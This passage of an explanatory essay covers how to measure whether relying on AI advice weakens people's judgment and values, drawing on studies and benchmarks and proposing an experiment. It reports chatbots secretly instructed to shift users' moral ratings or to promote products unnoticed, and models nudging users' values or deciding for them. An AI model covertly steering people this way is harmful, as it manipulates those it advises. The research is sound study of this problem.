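In the last case, a company has spent $90 million on a product that will probably fail, and needs $10 million more to launch it. The AI recommends launching, to protect the money already spent. This is bad advice because the $90 million is gone either way. The comparison group answers the first two cases without AI, then gets the same bad advice on the last one. If good advice makes people too trusting, the managers who received good advice earlier should move further towards launching than the comparison group.

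The trial is complete, but the registry listed no results in November 2026. It recruited 102 eligible managers instead of the planned 200, so it can reliably detect only a fairly large effect. The good advice also names the reasoning error in each case, which may teach managers to look for errors and offset some of the extra trust. The trial tests whether people notice bad reasoning about money, which is different from noticing that advice conflicts with what they care about.

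### Giving advice that conflicts with a person's values

To test whether the line has been crossed, a researcher has to know what the person values before giving any advice. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, built most of what such a test needs. They gave 121 people a 21-item questionnaire, based on Schwartz's theory of values, that describes people with different values and asks respondents how similar each one is to them. They then presented eight dilemmas, each a conflict between two values, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare a work presentation. If someone's answers put caring for others above achievement, going to the party is the choice that fits their values.

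The researcher could then advise that person to stay home. The person passes if she rejects the advice, or follows it but says what she is giving up. She fails if she follows it without noticing any conflict.

Scoring is harder than this sounds, because one value can support either choice. A father who puts his family first might turn down a promotion to be at home, or take it because the money would help his children. Park and colleagues varied the decision and the reasons separately, and asked people which of three AI advisers they would rather consult. People most often (40% of the time) picked the adviser that argued for the opposite decision from their own values. A father who takes the promotion after hearing such an argument hasn't necessarily failed the test. A clearer test would use advice that argues from a value he ranks low.

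People may reject that kind of advice for poor reasons, though, and someone who does the opposite of what an adviser recommends is still letting the adviser determine the answer. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people discussed US defence spending with a chatbot that presented the same facts in either pacifist or fiscally conservative terms. They moved in the intended direction when the framing matched their values and in the opposite direction when it clashed with them.

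Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, came closer to testing for lasting change. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, using a nine-point scale. Participants then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to push their ratings towards the other end of the scale, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral topics.

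When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, as it did with only about half the participants, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and then to 4.7. Ratings hardly changed after the neutral conversations. Participants found both chatbots about equally likable and convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude from this that participants were unaware of the steering, but that doesn't quite follow, since people can like someone who is obviously arguing with them.

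Extreme ratings also tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, and this chatbot pushed in the same direction. The neutral cases started near the middle, so they are a poor check for this drift, although Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out. If they are right, a short conversation can shift a moral judgment for at least two weeks. But they didn't record what the participants valued, so the new ratings may have fitted those values better or worse than the old ones did.

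### Secret swaps and requests for reasons

A researcher can also repeat the secret swap from the choice blindness experiments with two recommendations instead of two photographs. If a person objects to the swap, she still knew what she wanted.

If she doesn't object, her response is a common one. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare pairs of AI-written answers and swapped four of each person's choices. The participants missed 91% of the swaps, and 39 people missed all four, so a single failure isn't a sign of damage. The test is useful only for comparing the same people before and after a period of heavy AI use, alongside a group that didn't use AI. It should also concern something they care about, because people catch more swaps when the subject is their own moral views.

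People sometimes notice a swap without objecting. Nine of Wu's participants never objected during the task but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, so researchers should ask at the end whether participants noticed anything. They should also reveal every swap, because earlier experiments found that people may go on preferring the option they were tricked into defending.

A researcher can ask the man for his reasons. It is a good sign if he explains his decision by something in his life that the assistant never mentioned, and a worse one if he can only repeat its phrases. But people are good at inventing reasons. One of Wu's participants had chosen a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it was wrong. A person may also know that he wants to stay without being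 able to say why. The man's reasons are more informative if he also wrote some down before the conversation, because the researcher can then see which ones are new.

### Why regret is not enough

It would be much simpler to ask people later whether they regret what they did. The trouble is that regret depends on two things:

share of choices regretted = share that don't fit the person's values × share of those that the person notices

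Suppose 20% of a woman's choices don't fit her values and she notices half of them. She regrets 10% of her choices. After a year of heavy AI use, 40% don't fit, but she now notices only a tenth of them, so she regrets 4%. A survey would show her regret falling by more than half while her bad choices doubled. (These numbers are invented, and the formula ignores choices that people regret only because they turned out badly.)

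Asking whether she endorses her choices has the same problem, since she will endorse choices that suit her poorly if she doesn't notice that they do. Margondai and colleagues describe an extreme case, preference inversion, in which a person prefers to keep delegating, can no longer do the task adequately alone, and denies or plays down the loss. They require all three conditions because someone who prefers help but could manage without it, or who knows what she has given up, may just be delegating sensibly.

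Regret is still worth recording when people express it. A low rate of regret is reassuring only if the same people can tell when advice conflicts with their values.

### A proposed experiment

No published study appears to have combined these tests over a long enough period. The following design could do so. All of its numbers are invented.

Researchers recruit 600 adults who rarely ask AI for personal advice. Participants rank their values and then face 30 dilemmas, each with one option that fits a value they ranked high and another that fits a value they ranked low. They decide ten of the dilemmas alone. On another ten, an AI recommends the option that fits the higher value. On the remaining ten, it recommends the other option and argues for it by appealing to the lower value. The researchers randomly choose which dilemmas come with which advice.

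Half the participants, chosen at random, then consult an ordinary AI assistant about their everyday decisions for eight weeks. The others make theirs without AI. Everyone repeats the test with new dilemmas, goes four weeks without AI, and takes the test one last time.

The table shows the share of choices that fit the higher-ranked value in three possible outcomes for the heavy users. The comparison group stays at its starting level throughout.

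| Outcome and time of test | Deciding alone | Advice for their values | Advice against their values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, at the start | 75% | 85% | 65% |
| Harmless reliance, after eight weeks | 75% | 86% | 64% |
| Harmless reliance, after the break | 75% | 85% | 65% |
| Temporary surrender, after eight weeks | 74% | 94% | 35% |
| Temporary surrender, after the break | 75% | 86% | 63% |
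| Lasting loss, after eight weeks | 57% | 93% | 33% |
| Lasting loss, after the break | 58% | 91% | 36% |

Even at the start, people choose against their higher-ranked value a quarter of the time, because a questionnaire can't capture everything that matters in a dilemma. Someone who tossed a coin would choose against that value half the time.

In the harmless case, daily use of the assistant made no difference to these scores. In temporary surrender, people followed almost any advice after eight weeks, but they still chose as well as ever when alone, and they resisted bad advice again after the break. In lasting loss, people's choices when alone barely reflected the values they had recorded, and a month without AI didn't help. A few hours of practice making decisions alone might help, so the researchers should try that before calling the loss permanent.

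The results could also be mixed. If people still decided well alone after the break but continued to follow bad advice, they would have kept their values but developed a habit of deferring.

With 300 people in each group, the group averages would be accurate to within about two percentage points, but one person's score, based on ten dilemmas, could easily be off by 25 points. This matters if Margondai and colleagues are right that people lose abilities suddenly, after delegating beyond some personal threshold. If each person's score drops sharply but at a different time, the group average declines smoothly and the individual drops aren't visible. To detect them, researchers would need to test people more often and use many more dilemmas per person.

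The dilemmas are also hypothetical. Someone may choose the birthday party in an experiment but stay home when a real presentation is due on Monday. A better but more expensive study would also follow some of the participants' real decisions.

### When good advice changes a person's values

A serious objection to this experiment is that it would record a change in someone's values as lasting loss even when the change is good for them. Suppose a woman ranked achievement above family at the start. Over the eight weeks, the assistant asked her good questions and she realised that she had been living for her career without enjoying it. She now chooses her family in most of the dilemmas, and she may be much better off for it.

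Having people rank their values again at every test helps distinguish a change in values from a loss of the ability to choose by them. If a woman's choices fit her old ranking 58% of the time and her new one 76% of the time, her values have changed, but she can still choose by them. If her choices fit neither ranking, losing that ability is a better explanation.

The new ranking might still have come from pressure. Researchers could test for this with informed reconsideration. They would show her both rankings and the conversations in between, tell her about any instructions the assistant had to favour one side, and give her the best case for her old view. After a week away from the assistant, she would rank her values again. A good reason that changed her mind should still seem good once she knows where it came from, while steering that depended on her not noticing it should lose some of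 its effect.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a similar experiment on shopping, in which 2,012 people chose an e-book. Some used a chatbot instructed to promote a randomly chosen fifth of the catalogue. Of these, 61% picked a promoted book, compared with 22% of those who used an ordinary search page with promoted books near the top. Fewer than a quarter of the people the chatbot steered noticed any bias.

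Participants could then keep the book or take a dollar instead. After the researchers told them about the promotion, they chose again. The share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points from roughly a third, so about one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds. The rest still kept the book, which a chatbot had persuaded many of them to choose. They may really have wanted to read it, or they may not have thought a dollar was worth reconsidering for. People would probably reconsider more carefully if the choice were about how to live.

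But reconsideration has the same weakness as regret. A woman who can no longer tell when advice conflicts with her values may approve of whatever ranking she has now. Her approval is therefore stronger evidence if she has also passed the test in which she is given advice that conflicts with her values.

Researchers could also randomly give some people an assistant that favours family and others one that favours career. If 80% of those who changed their ranking stood by the change after full disclosure, whichever assistant they'd had, that would suggest that people mostly approve of wherever they end up. If 80% of those who had moved towards family stood by the change but only 30% of those who had moved towards career did, people would not simply be approving of wherever they ended up.

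### Tests of the assistant

Most existing large-scale tests examine AI assistants, which are easier to study than people because they can answer thousands of questions in an afternoon. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model supports its users' agency. A language model writes 500 user messages for each of six behaviours, and another model marks each reply out of ten, subtracting points for listed faults. The table gives the average across 25 models.

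| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Prefers something odd, such as palindromes, to money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision, and promises to act on the answer | 39.2% |
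| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a close personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

The test about deferring important decisions resembles the case of the man and his partner. Models typically hesitated and then recommended something anyway. Anthropic's models scored highest on this test (59.5%) and xAI's scored lowest (17.8%). But Anthropic's models scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation (25.1%), so a model that declines to decide for people may still nudge them towards conventional goals. OpenAI's models ranged from 2% to 49% on deferring decisions, so a company's average can obscure large differences between its models.

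Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people rate some of the replies that the marking model scored. The model agreed moderately with their average rating (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and individual raters agreed less with one another (0.32). So people disagree considerably about what supports agency. This is understandable, because a user who begs for a decision and gets a list of questions may not feel supported. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as targets.

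The newest models in those results date from 2025, and each test consists of one message and one reply. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* covers ten newer models in 48,540 longer simulated conversations. On agency and purpose, the models showed the desired behaviours in 56% of tests and avoided the harmful ones in 44%. On learning, the figures were 46% and 16%. In one conversation, a model first offered a balanced way to think about a job offer. It told the user to turn the job down only after they pressed for a definite answer, so a test with a single reply would have missed this.

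These conversations were designed to put pressure on the models, so the figures don't measure how often such things happen in ordinary use. MIT Media Lab also acknowledges that passing a test of support for agency does not show that users become more autonomous. A model could pass every test while its users still hand over their decisions, perhaps by asking again until the model gives in.

The prompts that Sharma and colleagues published for rating conversations work on real users' conversations. Another company could apply them to its own records and compare the rates. But they rely on regret to identify value judgments that were actually distorted, so they have the same weakness as a survey of regret.

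### What one person can check alone

People worried about their own habits can try some of these tests themselves. The easiest is to write down an answer before asking the AI. Margondai and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and others in which people followed wrong AI suggestions less often when they were made to think before or while seeing them, although they disliked the extra effort. This is fairly good evidence of an immediate benefit, but nobody has yet shown that the habit prevents a decline over months or years.

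A person can also easily check an ordinary skill by doing a familiar task without AI every few weeks and comparing the result with older work. The check is sound if they have older work to compare and don't choose an unusually easy task. For example, the manager could write one review a month from scratch and time herself.

*PAUSE* (Alam, 2026) presents a free web questionnaire that asks how often in the past two weeks a person let AI do their reasoning, creative work, learning or communication. The questionnaire also includes two short exercises, one of which is to list uses for a common object in 90 seconds. It then gives each area a score from 0 to 100, where higher means more offloading. Alam states that there is no evidence that the scores are reliable or valid. Researchers have validated other questionnaires, such as AIDep-22, which measures dependence on AI. Neither kind would measure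 whether the man's choices fit his values.

Someone who asks an AI about a quarrel with his partner could first write a dated note saying what he wants from a relationship, what he would give up for it, and which way he is leaning. He could reread the note after the conversation and again some months later, and if he has changed his mind, ask himself what changed it. He could also open a new chat and describe the quarrel as his partner would. If the assistant takes her side just as firmly, its first verdict was worth little. Both checks are sensible, but apparently nobody has tested whether they protect anyone's judgment.

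He can't test himself with a secret swap or planted advice, so the ability to notice a conflict is the hardest of the three to check alone. If he has lost that ability, he may read his old note and feel only that he used to be naive. A friend who has known him for years could read the note and say whether he still sounds like himself, although friends also tend to assume that his real views are the ones they share.
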